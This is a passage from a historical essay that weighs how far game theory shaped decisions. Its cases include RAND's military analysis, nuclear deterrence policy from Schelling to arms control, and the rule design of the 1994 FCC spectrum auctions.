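Accounts of the period differ. When RAND reissued Dresher's 1961 textbook *Games of Strategy* in 2007, it said he had written the book during "the heyday of Game Theory at RAND". The Black Vault's list includes air-war and missile games from as late as 1959, so the output was small but steady. Dalkey credited "a few hardy souls" with solving several attack-and-defence games and missile duels. He did not think their results amounted to "an overwhelming story for game theory", but he considered the prevailing pessimism premature.

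He also said that nobody had tested the results. Real engagements were too rare and manoeuvres were a doubtful imitation of war, so a solved game yielded only a hypothesis. He proposed a smaller role for games. A simple war game would search thousands of pairs of strategies and discard any strategy that another matched or beat, whatever the enemy did. In trial runs, this never left more than six strategies on either side. Analysts would then examine the remaining strategies with a more detailed simulation, and finally with a program that matched individual weapons to targets.

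Much of RAND's attention had by then moved elsewhere. Weintraub explains that after the war the Air Force could no longer buy everything and needed ways to choose between competing programmes. Mathematicians developed "programming", the search for the best use of limited resources, and it soon overshadowed games. The two subjects are closely related. The convoy's problem, for instance, is to find the smallest number *v* for which 4*p* ≤ *v* and 2(1 − *p*) ≤ *v*, which is a linear programme. In the preface to his 1966 edition, Williams admitted that his book had become obsolete in one important respect and added a chapter on a general method that had grown out of linear programming. The mathematics of zero-sum games thus survived as a special case of optimisation. By the 1960s systems analysis dominated RAND's interests.

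### Wohlstetter's bomber bases

The RAND mathematician Edwin Paxson coined the term "systems analysis" for comparing complete alternatives, such as two ways of basing a bomber fleet, by what they cost and what they achieve under various conditions. RAND's best-known example is the work of Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues on where to keep the Air Force's bombers. Wohlstetter judged that bases near the Soviet Union were vulnerable to surprise attack. In *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), the journalist Fred Kaplan attributed this judgement to the influence of game theory.

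In a study that went online in 2012, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues compared basing systems for the bombing force of 1956 to 1961. They looked at how far each base was from its targets, from good entry points into enemy defences, from its sources of supply, and from the places where an enemy could launch an attack on it. They worked out how these distances together affected costs and losses.

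An invented example shows the reasoning. Suppose a budget buys either 500 bombers at overseas bases or 300 at home with tankers to refuel them. If a surprise attack destroyed 70 per cent of the bombers overseas but 20 per cent of those at home, 150 would survive overseas and 240 at home, so the smaller home force would have more bombers left. The comparison is useful, but the attack is an assumption, like the convoy staff's estimate from old logbooks of where the raider would go.

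Wohlstetter and colleagues did consider how the enemy might deploy its defences in response to the choice of bases. This is the closest the study's stated method comes to a game, but it doesn't meet O'Neill's test for a game model. The RAND outline *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design* does use the word "minimax", the game theorist's term for limiting one's worst loss, in discussing overseas and intercontinental bases. But its list of disasters that could deny the use of a base includes bad weather, which has no strategy, alongside enemy bombing and the defection of an ally.

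*Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, a history of RAND's wargames, quotes Wohlstetter in 1991 dismissing as "a vast exaggeration" the idea that RAND's scientists had used game theory to reach authoritative decisions. He had a motive to say this, because critics had long used the phrase "game theory" to portray RAND's staff as heartless. But the method of the base study supports him. If the study changed where the Air Force kept its bombers, that is a success for systems analysis. It doesn't meet even the first grade of evidence for game theory, because the study had no game model to brief anyone on.

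Wargames cause a similar confusion. In a wargame, people play the two sides, and nobody has to solve anything. In the mid-1950s RAND's mathematicians and its social scientists each built a "Cold War Game", and *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* compares them. The mathematicians wanted to put numbers for human behaviour into payoff tables, but could not produce useful ones. Their players resorted to nuclear weapons several times. In one session the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and a fictional Middle East then occupied them both. The social scientists' players never used a nuclear weapon, and one participant recalled a sense of "crushing responsibility". The history attributes the difference to realism and emotion. That is plausible, but the two games differed in too many ways for the comparison to isolate a cause. The social scientists' non-mathematical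 model spread furthest from RAND, as universities and the State Department adopted it.

| Method | Where the enemy's actions come from | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Game theory | The analyst derives them from the enemy's payoffs | A strategy, often with odds attached |
| Systems analysis | The analyst assumes them, usually in several versions | A ranking of alternatives by cost and effect |
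| Wargame | A person decides them during play | One possible course of events, and the experience of living through it |

RAND's staff kept game theory and wargaming apart. *The implications of some game-theoretic analyses for war gaming* examined whether wargaming was a suitable way to find the best strategies, using air-war games that mathematicians had already solved.

### Was application only decoration?

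Historians disagree about how much credit game theory deserves after the other two methods are given theirs. According to Weintraub, Erickson sees early game theory as a loose collection of metaphors, notation and techniques that various groups adapted to their own purposes. Weintraub writes that it helped to frame and solve a number of problems in operational planning during the 1950s, but he does not link it to any particular decision. Their account is good evidence that military analysts used game models, but it supports at most the first grade, that decision-makers heard about the results.

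O'Neill's survey credits the tactical work but finds few decisions it influenced. Even the wartime precedent is doubtful. Philip Morse, who had overseen US research on anti-submarine operations, calculated mixed strategies for a submarine running a patrolled corridor and for the patrols hunting it. A later writer claimed that such theory decided the Battle of the Atlantic, but O'Neill judged that it probably never directed a real decision. He also warns that much military game theory is kept secret, sometimes even from other game theorists with a clearance. The lack of a record is therefore weaker evidence that game theory had no influence here than it would be in economics.

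Vahrenkamp goes further and says that "application is only decoration". In his view, mathematicians borrowed a military or economic story, removed everything social or political from it, and invented payoffs at their desks. Williams's bomber example fits this description well. A practical label also brought in money. The US Navy's research office paid for a 1950 volume of papers on games as part of a logistics project, but the editors stated in the foreword that they intended no applications.

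Vahrenkamp's argument about mixed strategies is much weaker. He says that they require a long series of repeated plays, whereas history happens only once, so nobody could bomb Hanoi with probability 0.3 and invade with probability 0.7. Choosing that way would be grotesque, but not because the decision is made only once. A commander can roll a die for a single decision. In the two-bomber problem, 86⅔ per cent is the chance that the bomb survives this mission, whether or not another follows. Air patrols and convoys are also repeated. O'Neill cites a 1955 report on British convoys in Malaya, where insurgents could either storm a convoy or snipe at it. Each day the officer in charge hid a piece of grass in one hand, and a comrade's guess determined the convoy's formation. This shows that people can use mixed strategies in the real world, but it isn't evidence of RAND's influence, because the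 soldiers came up with the practice themselves and their method gave even odds regardless of what the payoffs required.

The best counterexample to Vahrenkamp comes from the Air Force. In 1964 General Glenn Kent completed a secret study of how to make a nuclear war less destructive, including whether to build a vast anti-missile system. His group used a model called Prim-Read theory, after its two originators. In the model, the defender divides interceptors among the sites it wants to protect. The attacker sees the division and the firing plans, then chooses targets.

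A simplified case shows why this favours the attacker. Twenty equally valuable cities have three interceptors each, and every interceptor stops one warhead. An attacker needs four warheads to destroy a city, so 20 warheads destroy five. If the defender adds one interceptor to every city, 20 in all, the attacker can still destroy five cities by adding five warheads. Protecting only some of the cities doesn't help, because the attacker will aim at the others. Kent's group, which also allowed for interceptors missing, concluded that the system would be expensive and that the other side could cancel it out for less by building more missiles.

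O'Neill considers this the most solid use of game theory in policy. The study strengthened the case for limiting such defences, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Kent, in *Thinking About America's Defense*, describes a related shift in policy from limiting damage to building forces that could survive an attack and strike back. The evidence clearly meets the first grade, because the model was part of an official study. The second grade, that officials would have decided differently without the model, is plausible but unproven. The treaty came eight years after the study, and O'Neill says only that the report "may have helped".

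Kent's group also avoided mixed strategies, the technique for which RAND's games were best known. Their model assumed that the attacker knows the defender's firing plans, which O'Neill thinks is its most questionable assumption. Without it, the defender would have needed a mixed strategy, which was unfamiliar to the operations researchers who worked on missile defence.

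## How much did game theory shape nuclear deterrence?

Kent studied what a missile defence would achieve if war came. Deterrence aims to prevent the war, and a threat is most successful when nobody has to carry it out. The best-known analysis of such threats is Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Schelling was an economist who worked with RAND and later shared a Nobel prize for work on game theory. He regarded pure conflict as a special case and treated most conflicts as a kind of bargaining.

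### Making a threat believable

Suppose the Soviet Union can seize West Berlin. On an invented scale of harm to the United States, losing the city rates 5 and a nuclear war rates 100. Once the city has fallen, starting a nuclear war would harm the United States far more than giving in. A Soviet leader who knows this will not believe an American threat to start one.

Schelling's first remedy is commitment, which means changing one's own payoffs in advance so that backing down becomes the worse choice. His examples include stretching a "trip wire" across the enemy's path and making the threat a matter of national honour. If the United States would lose more than 100 by retreating, it would fight, and a Soviet leader who understands that should leave the city alone. The danger is that both sides commit themselves before either notices that the other has.

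His second remedy is a threat that leaves something to chance. The defender takes a step that might lead to war, rather than promising certain war. Suppose the Soviet Union would gain 1 by seizing the city and lose 50 in a war. A 3 per cent risk of war is then enough to deter it, because the expected value of seizing the city is 0.97 × 1 − 0.03 × 50, or about −0.5. The United States would lose 5 if the city fell and 100 in a war, so it would accept any risk of war below 5 per cent to save the city. It can therefore credibly threaten a 3 per cent risk of war, but not certain war. In practice, no government can set the risk that precisely.

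Schelling also studied how people coordinate when they can't talk. He asked students where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if the two had arranged nothing, and the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Station. Any place and time is an equilibrium if both people choose it, so they need a focal point, an answer that stands out to both. In a limited war, "no nuclear weapons" can be a focal point because both sides can recognise that limit without negotiating it. Focal points depend on what people find conspicuous, and Schelling accepted that nobody could work out the principles of successful play in such games by deduction alone.

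### The fear of surprise attack

The book's most formal chapter is about mutual fear. An armed householder meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may shoot because he fears the other is about to, out of the same fear. Schelling gave two nuclear powers the following payoffs, with the first side's listed first.

| | Second side waits | Second side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| First side waits | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
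| First side attacks | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Like the stag hunt, this game has two equilibria. If the other side waits, waiting brings 1 and attacking only 0.5. If the other side attacks, waiting brings −0.5 and attacking brings 0. Both sides prefer the peaceful equilibrium, but each needs some confidence that the other will wait before it will wait too.

Schelling worked out how much. He supposed that each side has a known probability *P* of attacking when it has no good reason to, perhaps through madness or an accident. Its opponent then expects

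- (1 − *P*) − 0.5*P* from waiting,
- 0.5(1 − *P*) from attacking.

Waiting is better as long as *P* is below one half. More generally, if a successful surprise attack is worth *h* to the attacker and costs the victim the same amount, waiting is better when

*P* < 1 − *h*.

Schelling had expected each side's fear to increase the other's, but in this model it doesn't. If *P* is 0.2 for both sides, both still wait, though waiting is now worth 0.64 instead of 1. If *P* is 0.8 for both, both attack and get 0, though they would have averaged 0.04 by waiting. Fear doesn't change their choices until *P* crosses the threshold, and then war is certain. O'Neill finds it ironic that people think game theory requires confidence in everyone's rationality, when the players in this early model worry about an irrational attack.

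The same condition shows the value of forces that can survive a first strike. Suppose victory is worth more than peace, with *h* = 1.5. Attacking is then better whatever the other side does, so peace is no longer an equilibrium. Now suppose both sides protect their missiles, so that a surprise attack succeeds only 40 per cent of the time and otherwise leads to the same result as simultaneous attack. A surprise attack is then worth 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 on average. Peace is an equilibrium again, and it holds as long as *P* is below 0.4. If the missiles are certain to survive, a surprise attack is worth nothing, and a side loses nothing by waiting even if the enemy is sure to attack.

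Protecting only one side's missiles is not enough. If American missiles are this safe but an American surprise attack would succeed 80 per cent of the time, attacking is worth 1.2 to the United States, more than peace is worth. Soviet leaders can work this out and will attack too, leaving both sides with 0. The United States would therefore gain by making its own surprise attack less effective, or by helping the Soviet Union protect its missiles. Schelling compared the two powers to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. A reminiscence of Schelling in War on the Rocks describes this as his addition to Wohlstetter's argument about vulnerable American bases.

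The formal theory was useful here because its algebra shows how much protection is enough, while the padlock conveys only the general idea. But the model assumes that both sides know the payoffs and each other's *P*, which real governments have to guess, and it leaves out the dispute between them. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, objects that surprise attacks unconnected to a political dispute are extremely rare. Even Pearl Harbor, the example that preoccupied American strategists, followed diplomatic demands that both governments knew made war likely.

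### Stability from macroeconomics

Schelling still wanted a model in which each side's fear increases the other's, so later in the chapter he tried giving each side a warning system. Making the system more sensitive reduces the chance of missing a real attack but increases the chance that a false alarm will trigger a war. A side that grows more worried makes its system more sensitive, which gives the other side more to worry about.

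Suppose that each side's chance of attacking by mistake rises by half a percentage point for every point added to the other's. A one-point increase on one side then grows to 1/(1 − 0.5²), or about 1.3 points, once both sides have finished adjusting. If each side's chance rises by 0.9 points instead, the increase grows to about 5.3 points. If it rises by a full point or more, the increase has no limit. Schelling called the first kind of system stable and the last explosive.

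An economist would recognise this as a multiplier, which Keynesians use to trace how one person's spending becomes another's income and leads to more spending. The historian Benjamin Wilson, on whose work Gavin draws, found that Schelling's idea of stability came from macroeconomics, which Schelling had practised in the 1940s. In this model each side reacts to what the other is doing now, whereas players in a game try to anticipate each other. Schelling did show that a game in which neither side can see the other's settings may lead to the same result, so he could have reached the idea through game theory, though he did not. He told an interviewer in 2007 that he had learned more about strategic behaviour from ancient Greek history and from watching salesmanship than from game theory.

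The model also implied a policy that neither superpower followed. If a surprise attack is worth less than peace, the two sides are equally likely to attack deliberately, and they must have identical warning systems, then they would do best to have no warning systems. Governments adopted the word "stability" but kept their warning radars.

### Berlin, 1961

Schelling's clearest contact with a president came during the crisis over West Berlin. In July 1961 he wrote a paper called "Nuclear Strategy in the Berlin Crisis". The *Memorandum for the President* (1961) that accompanied John F. Kennedy's reading on 21 July lists the paper as item 11 and calls it "very intelligent". It adds that if Kennedy found the paper persuasive, he would want the Defense Department to work on the "hideous jump" between conventional war and a single all-out nuclear attack. According to Gavin, Kennedy read the paper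 that weekend, and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, noted that it had made a "deep impression".

Schelling's paper applies the idea of a threat that leaves something to chance. He argued that if the United States used nuclear weapons over Berlin, it should use a few of them to raise the risk of general war and show its resolve, and that destroying the targets would be incidental. The paper has no payoff table or equilibrium, so it does not meet O'Neill's test for a game model.

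The archive shows that Kennedy read Schelling's ideas, but not that they changed his decisions. He had other proposals to consider as well. According to a summary by the National Security Archive, he and key officials briefly considered a limited first strike on Soviet military targets, which would have had nearly the opposite purpose to Schelling's plan. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, thought Schelling's plan was "a mug's game", objecting in effect that Schelling hadn't followed the escalation far enough. If one side used three weapons, the other might use six and the first would answer with twelve, until somebody decided that it was better to strike first on a large scale.

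Schelling also helped arrange crisis games for officials. The Hoover Institution's *BERLIN CRISIS Game, 1961* (1961) records a four-move game with two teams of about four players on 8–11 September, and another game at Camp David from 29 September to 1 October. In August, Nitze (1961) drew up a list of proposed participants, apparently for these games. It includes Bundy, Henry Kissinger and the former secretary of state Dean Acheson, and puts Schelling in an "observer-administrative group".

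A participant in the games of those years told the broadcaster WGBH that the organisers had expected it to be easy to push the teams to the brink of nuclear war. They fed the teams false information about each other to provoke them, but this rarely worked. The participant thought senior American officials were cautious even in a game, and expected the same of the Soviets. Officials also learned from the games that speed often mattered more than numbers, because a platoon that could arrive within a day might achieve as much as a larger force that came later. In another game, Americans, French, British and Germans tested a plan with agreed decisions for each stage of a crisis, but they argued about which stage they were in rather than what to do next.

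Senior officials clearly took part in these exercises and drew lessons from them, which cannot be shown for most of the games RAND solved. But the exercises were wargames, not game theory. Kennedy sent troops down the autobahn to Berlin in August, before the September game, so the game cannot have led to that decision.

### The hotline and arms control

The Moscow–Washington hotline opened in 1963 as a teletype link. Several people had proposed it, including Schelling, Gerard Smith of the State Department, and Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine. Schelling credited a thriller, *Red Alert*, with making governments more aware of the need. Slow communications during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 then made the need urgent.

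The surprise-attack game helps explain why a hotline could work. Schelling observed that if the burglar and the householder could talk, they could agree not to shoot, and neither would gain by cheating. In a prisoner's dilemma, both would still gain by cheating, so talk alone would achieve little. This is a real insight into when communication helps, but a magazine editor had already called for a hotline without relying on it.

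The case for game theory's influence is stronger in arms control. Gavin reports that within weeks of the inauguration, members of the incoming Kennedy administration received *Strategy and Arms Control*, which Schelling wrote with Morton Halperin. That year Schelling also led an official panel on war by accident, miscalculation and surprise attack. Gavin says the idea of stability arguably provided the intellectual framework for the 1972 agreements limiting missiles and missile defences.

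The surprise-attack game supports the least intuitive part of that framework, which is that an anti-missile system makes striking first more attractive even though it is defensive. An attacker who has already destroyed most of the enemy's missiles can use the system to stop the few that survive. Kent's group had meanwhile argued against such systems on grounds of cost. Both arguments supported the same treaty, so it is hard to say how much either contributed. The people who used the word "stability" did not mean the mathematical condition in Schelling's chapter and, as Gavin points out, never settled on a single definition.

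Gavin also finds that Schelling's advice had conflicting aims. In his work on arms control, Schelling sought to reduce the risk of an unwanted war, but in his Berlin paper he proposed exploiting that risk. The same model of risk can be used for either purpose, but a government can't easily pursue both at once.

### North Vietnam

The most damaging claim about Schelling's influence concerns the American bombing of North Vietnam, which began in earnest in 1965. Schelling's friend and protégé John McNaughton was then the assistant secretary of defense for international security affairs. Gavin says that the Johnson administration, through McNaughton's plans, applied Schelling's belief that measured, gradually increasing force could change an opponent's behaviour. The aim was to make North Vietnam stop supporting the insurgency in the South without defeating its army. Schelling's *Arms and Influence*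 (1966) presented the bombing in similar terms, as "aimed at decisions as much as bridges", according to a description published by the Rising Powers Initiative.

That book appeared after the bombing had started, so it shows how Schelling interpreted the campaign, not what caused it. But Kaplan reports that McNaughton had consulted Schelling in 1964 about what bombing might achieve, and that after more than an hour they could not work out what to demand of North Vietnam or how to tell whether it had complied. Schelling's one piece of advice was that a campaign that had not succeeded within a few weeks never would, but the bombing went on for more than three years.

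The general idea of coercive bombing plausibly reached the planners through McNaughton. But this evidence doesn't show that anyone solved a game, and the planners seem to have ignored the one limit that Schelling suggested. We can therefore learn little about formal game theory from the bombing's failure, but more about the conceptual use of game theory. The phrase "sending a signal" can make a plan sound reasoned when nobody has established what the other side would have to do in response.

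Amadae (2018) reports in *Computable Rationality, NUTS, and the Nuclear Leviathan* that analysts at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency used the prisoner's dilemma to model Richard Nixon's later choice about whether to escalate. This suggests that some officials used game models, but not that Nixon followed one.

### Did game theory define deterrence?

Amadae, a critic of game theory, makes the broadest claim for its importance. In her view it "came to define the nuclear security dilemma" and favoured preparing to fight and win a nuclear war over mutual assured destruction, in which each side relies on its ability to destroy the other in reply. She gives the full argument in *Prisoners of Reason* (2015). Schelling defended assured destruction, she says, but modelled the standoff as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would rather exploit the other than cooperate. Once deterrence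 has failed, killing millions of the enemy's civilians achieves nothing, so a player who cares only about consequences would not do it, and the threat is not credible. A force that can fight and prevail at every level seems to solve the problem, and Jimmy Carter made that official policy in 1980 with Presidential Directive 59.

Amadae identifies a real difficulty with threats of massive retaliation, but her historical argument is less convincing. In Schelling's surprise-attack game, both sides initially prefer peace to a successful attack, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma only when the fear of irrational attack is high. Amadae herself traces Carter's directive to a 1974 policy that Nixon signed and to the ideas of the defence secretary James Schlesinger. Even if the directive is consistent with game theory, that doesn't show that anyone used game theory to arrive at it. Her chapter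 opens with a passage in which the political scientists Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal credit rational deterrence theory with unmatched influence on American foreign policy, but describe its power as "conceptual, not mathematical".

The rival view is that game theory gave nuclear strategists a vocabulary and little else. O'Neill calls its influence on nuclear strategy a myth. He found almost no game models in the classic writings, apart from Schelling's and a 1958 model by Morton Kaplan. Donald Brennan, a strategist at the Hudson Institute, estimated in 1965 that his centre's reports might fill twenty feet of shelf, and that he could count on one hand the pages that discussed concepts from game theory. A later survey of 177 nuclear strategists outside government found only two mathematicians among them. Even the payoff table for chicken, now a standard picture of a nuclear crisis, dates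 only from 1965, when the peace activist Anatol Rapoport drew it up.

Schelling's own experience supports O'Neill. In his 1980 preface he admitted that he had wrongly hoped game theorists would turn to practical problems. A journal editor had recently made him remove some small payoff tables from an article on arms control in case they intimidated readers. But he also recalled a visit from John Strachey, a former British defence minister, who said the book had transformed his thinking. Strachey had known that enemies could have common interests, but he had assumed that these were separable from the conflict. His example suggests that a vocabulary is worth more than the word "only" implies. The evidence strongly supports O'Neill on the narrower point that almost no strategists derived their doctrines from solved games.

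Zagare (2018), in *Explaining the Long Peace*, argues that classical deterrence theory was not even good game theory. Schelling and many others modeled a nuclear crisis as a game of chicken, in which war is the worst outcome for both sides. A country under attack would then do better to give in than to retaliate, so an aggressor could strike safely. To explain why nobody did, Schelling had to assume that leaders believed their opponents would retaliate irrationally. Schelling's leaders are, as Zagare puts it, rational when being deterred and irrational when deterring others, and a theory that can switch between these two assumptions can explain any outcome.

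Zagare's alternative ranks the outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma, with each side preferring victory to peace, peace to war, and war to losing. He adds a move that lets a side retaliate if attacked, which it will do because it prefers war to losing. An aggressor therefore gets war instead of victory, and would have done better to keep the peace. It is now an equilibrium for both sides to wait, ready to retaliate, but it is also an equilibrium for both to attack.

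This removes the inconsistency but requires a strong assumption. Zagare's leaders prefer mutual destruction to surrender even after deterrence has failed, and Schelling and Amadae worried about whether real leaders would. Threats that leave something to chance partly solve this problem, because a leader only has to accept a small risk of war and never has to choose war outright. But Zagare cites large comparative studies that cast doubt on whether Schelling's bargaining tactics work in practice.

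### The war that did not happen

Field (2014), in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur*, treats the Cold War as decisive evidence against game theory. He argues that game theory with purely self-interested players predicted a nuclear war, as von Neumann did, and that the war never came. Zagare replies that the prediction follows only if the conflict is modeled as the wrong game, and that his own model allows for peace.

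Forty years without a nuclear war is limited evidence for a theory of deterrence. If one theory implies a 0.1 per cent chance of war each year and another implies 1 per cent, the chance of forty peaceful years is 96 per cent under the first and 67 per cent under the second, a ratio of only 1.4 to 1. Even against a theory that implies 2 per cent a year, the ratio is only about 2.2 to 1.

Close calls may be more informative than the absence of nuclear war. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) turned Schelling's account of brinkmanship into a numerical model of the Cuban missile crisis, and their figures suggest that the crisis came very close to war. If they are right, the peace depended partly on luck. American doctrine moved from assured destruction towards war-fighting, and there was no nuclear war under either, so the peace doesn't show which was safer. Schelling's surprise-attack game and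 Zagare's retaliation game each have one equilibrium with war and one without, so a nuclear war would also have been consistent with them.

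## What did game theory contribute to the first US spectrum auctions?

Game theory is easier to judge in auctions than in Cold War deterrence, because auctions produce prices and their designers can rehearse them in a laboratory. Advocates of game theory are especially proud of the radio licence auctions that the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began on 25 July 1994. Economists used the theory for mechanism design, choosing rules meant to produce an efficient result, in which the licences go to the firms that value them most.

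The FCC had long chosen between applicants at hearings, which could take years. In 1982 Congress replaced the hearings with lotteries, and nearly 400,000 applications for cellular licences followed. In the Technology Policy Institute's *Beauty Contests to Auctions* (2024), the Stanford auction theorist Paul Milgrom recalls that a dentist or a flight attendant could enter the lotteries on the same terms as a phone company. The phone companies then bought licences from the winners.

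In August 1993 a new law authorised auctions and gave the FCC a year to start one, but nobody at the agency was an expert on them. Evan Kwerel, an FCC economist, wrote a first set of proposals that cited the academic literature in footnotes, and companies that wanted to know how the proposals would affect them telephoned the people he had cited. According to *The Greatest Auction in History*, by McAfee, McMillan and Wilkie, prospective bidders hired Milgrom, his Stanford colleague Robert Wilson and Preston McAfee of the University of Texas, while John McMillan of the University of California, San Diego, advised the FCC.

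### Licences that are worth more together

The licences were for a new generation of mobile phones and pagers. For the phones, the FCC divided the country into 51 large trading areas, subdivided those into 492 smaller ones, and offered several blocks of frequencies in each. A phone company with licences in neighbouring areas can offer seamless roaming, avoid interference at the boundaries and spread its advertising costs. The best combinations of licences were hard to foresee. McAfee and colleagues mention that some earlier buyers of cellular licences had assembled spidery territories that followed the interstate highways. The new rules therefore had to let bidders choose their own combinations.

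Selling licences one at a time is risky for a firm that values them more together than separately. Suppose a firm values two licences at 10 together but at only 2 each separately. It pays 4 for the first, hoping to get the second cheaply, and then meets a rival willing to pay 7 for the second. If the firm outbids the rival, it pays 11 for a pair worth 10 and loses 1. If it stops, it keeps a licence worth 2 that cost it 4 and loses 2, so it does better to outbid the rival. Economists call this risk the exposure problem.

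The result is also inefficient. If the losing bidder for the first licence valued it at 4, two separate owners would have valued the licences at 11 in total.

A cautious firm can avoid the trap by never bidding more than 2 for the first licence, but the result can be inefficient. If the rivals value the licences at only 4 and 3, they will win both, even though the pair is worth 7 to them and 10 to the cautious firm. Paying 4 for the first licence leads to a profit of 3 if the second rival is weak (values the second licence at 3) and a loss of 1 if it is strong (values it at 7), so the risk is worth taking if the chance of a weak rival is above one in four. In a one-at-a-time auction, the firm has to guess that chance before it has seen any bids on the second licence.

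### The winner's curse

Bidders also had to guess how much a licence would earn. Suppose it would earn the same for any owner, and each firm's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 30 too low and 30 too high. The estimates are right on average, but the firm with the highest one tends to win. With *n* firms, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by an average of

30(*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1).

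Suppose several firms bid for a license that is worth the same to all of them, and each firm's estimate of that value is independently off by up to 30 units in either direction, with every error equally likely. The highest estimate will be too high by an average of 15 units with three firms and 24 with nine. If firms bid their estimates in sealed envelopes and the winner pays its bid, the winner will usually lose money, which is called the winner's curse. Sensible firms allow for this by bidding less than their estimates, which reduces the seller's revenue.

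*Theory, Experiment and the Federal Communications Commission Spectrum Auctions*, by Banks, Olson and colleagues, reviews experiments in which inexperienced subjects bid their estimates of an item's value or more and lost money on average. With practice, most subjects learned to bid low enough to make a profit. The telecom companies had expert advisers but no experience of an auction like the FCC's.

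### How the auction worked

The FCC chose a simultaneous multiple-round auction, which works as follows.

1. Each bidder makes an upfront payment, and the FCC puts all the licences on sale at once.
2. In each round, bidders enter bids on any of the individual licences. The FCC then publishes the bids, and the highest bid on each licence becomes its standing bid.
3. A new bid must exceed the standing bid by a minimum increment of between 5 and 20 per cent. The more bidding there has been, the larger the increment.
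4. Each bidder must stay active on a set fraction of the licences it hopes to win, either by holding the standing bid or by making a new one. If it doesn't, it loses the right to win so many. It also gets five waivers, which excuse it from bidding.
5. A bidder may withdraw a standing bid, but it must make up the difference if the licence then sells for less.
6. Bidding stays open on every licence until a round passes with no new bids on any of them.

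The last rule lets a firm switch to a different set of licences if its first choice becomes too expensive. But it gives every firm a reason to wait and see what the others will pay, and if they all wait, nobody bids. The standard remedy, from Charles Plott, an experimental economist at Caltech, was to give the auction some chance of ending at any moment. That gets firms bidding, but the auction may stop before the licences reach the right firms. Milgrom and Wilson invented the activity rule (step 4) as an alternative.

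The FCC raised the required fraction in three stages. To see why, suppose four firms each want 9 of 12 licences, so demand is three times supply.

| Stage | Required activity | Licences each firm must be active on | Total for four firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 33% | 3 | 12 |
| Second | 67% | 6 | 24 |
| Third | 100% | 9 | 36 |

In the first stage, each firm can satisfy the rule by holding the standing bid on three licences. No firm has to make a new bid, so prices can stall even though the firms still want three times as many licences as there are. In the second stage, the firms need 24 active positions and there are only 12 standing bids, so some firms must make new bids. Starting at 100 per cent would also have kept prices moving, but made it hard for a firm to switch between groups of licences early on, when it knew least about prices.

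The withdrawal rule reduces the exposure problem. If the firm that values the pair at 10 has a standing bid of 4 on the first licence and the price of the second rises past 6, it can give up on the pair and withdraw its bid. The penalty is small if another firm then takes the first licence for slightly less than 4, but it may be the full 4 if no other firm wants the licence, so some of the risk remains.

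Milgrom also argued for raising prices in large steps. If prices rise in steps of 10 per cent, the wrong firm can win only when the two highest valuations are within about 10 per cent of each other. If the chance of that is one in ten, and the loss is then at most 10 per cent, the expected loss is at most 1 per cent. Halving the step reduces that to a quarter of 1 per cent but makes the auction take about twice as long. McAfee and colleagues report that the argument persuaded most of the economists, but that the FCC and the companies remained wary of large steps. The FCC instead tied the size of the step to the amount of bidding.

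### Where theory gave an answer

In an open auction, a firm that sees others bidding high learns that they also think the licence is valuable, so it has less reason to fear the winner's curse. Milgrom and Robert Weber had shown in a 1982 model that this raises the seller's average revenue when bidders are alike. When bidders differ, open bidding also helps the licence go to the firm that values it most. Suppose a strong firm values a licence at 10 and a weak one values it at 8. In a sealed auction, the strong firm might expect little competition, offer 7 and lose to the weak firm's offer of 7.5. In an open auction, it would see the higher bid and raise its own.

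Theory also provides arguments against open bidding. If firms have agreed not to compete, open bids let them immediately spot and punish any firm that breaks the agreement. Firms that dislike risk also tend to bid more when bids are sealed. The models give the direction of each effect, but they could not show which would be largest in this auction. McMillan described the FCC's choice of open bidding as a judgement call. McAfee and colleagues add that nobody expected an organised conspiracy. As a precaution, the FCC published bidders' numbers instead of their names at the first auction, but companies bid from booths, and it was fairly easy to work out whose number was whose.

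Banks and colleagues object that the case for open bidding relied on an assumption that nobody had tested. They write a licence's value to a firm as

*V* = *αP* + (1 − *α*)*C*,

where *P* is a part that depends on the firm, *C* is a part that is the same for everyone, and *α* is between 0 and 1. They argue that the 1982 result about revenue supports open bidding only if *α* is close to 0, and that nobody knew its value for radio licences. If *α* were exactly 0, every firm would value the licence equally and any allocation would be efficient, although efficiency was the auction's main purpose. For values in between, they report, theorists had shown that such an auction has no bidding equilibrium. (Nash's proof covers only games with finitely many moves, whereas these models let firms bid any amount.)

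This is a strong objection to treating the revenue theorem as proof. Experiments don't support the theorem very well either. In one study by John Kagel and Dan Levin, open auctions produced lower average prices than sealed ones, because subjects in the sealed auctions overbid even more. But the example of the strong and weak firms works even when *α* is 1, so the argument that open bidding is more efficient still holds.

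*Simultaneous or sequential sale.* Theory gave a clearer answer here, in favour of simultaneous sale. Bidders whose valuations depend on the whole set of licences need to see all the prices together. A sequential sale can also produce very different prices for similar items. McAfee's *Auction Design for the Real World* cites RCA's sale of seven similar satellite transponders in 1981. The first sold for $14.4 million and the sixth for $10.7 million. The first buyer sued, and the FCC annulled the results.

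Even so, most of the economists at first favoured selling the licences in sequence, because nobody had run a simultaneous auction of this kind and it seemed too complicated. But they could not agree on an order. Various parties proposed starting with the largest areas, starting with the smallest, going from east to west, or going from west to east, and each order favoured different firms. Selling dozens of licences a day would also have forced companies to make billion-dollar decisions within hours, with no time to learn from the bidding.

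The remaining worry was complexity. Milgrom decided to show that the auction could run on the spreadsheets of the day. His client refused to pay for the work, so he hired a research assistant with his own money. He gave Kwerel a floppy disk with two spreadsheets, one for a bidder and one for the auctioneer, that exchanged bids and rejected any that broke the rules. On 8 March 1994 the FCC adopted the simultaneous design. Stanford University News Service's *FCC to try novel auction for selling personal communication licenses* credited the design to economists at Stanford and the University of Texas.

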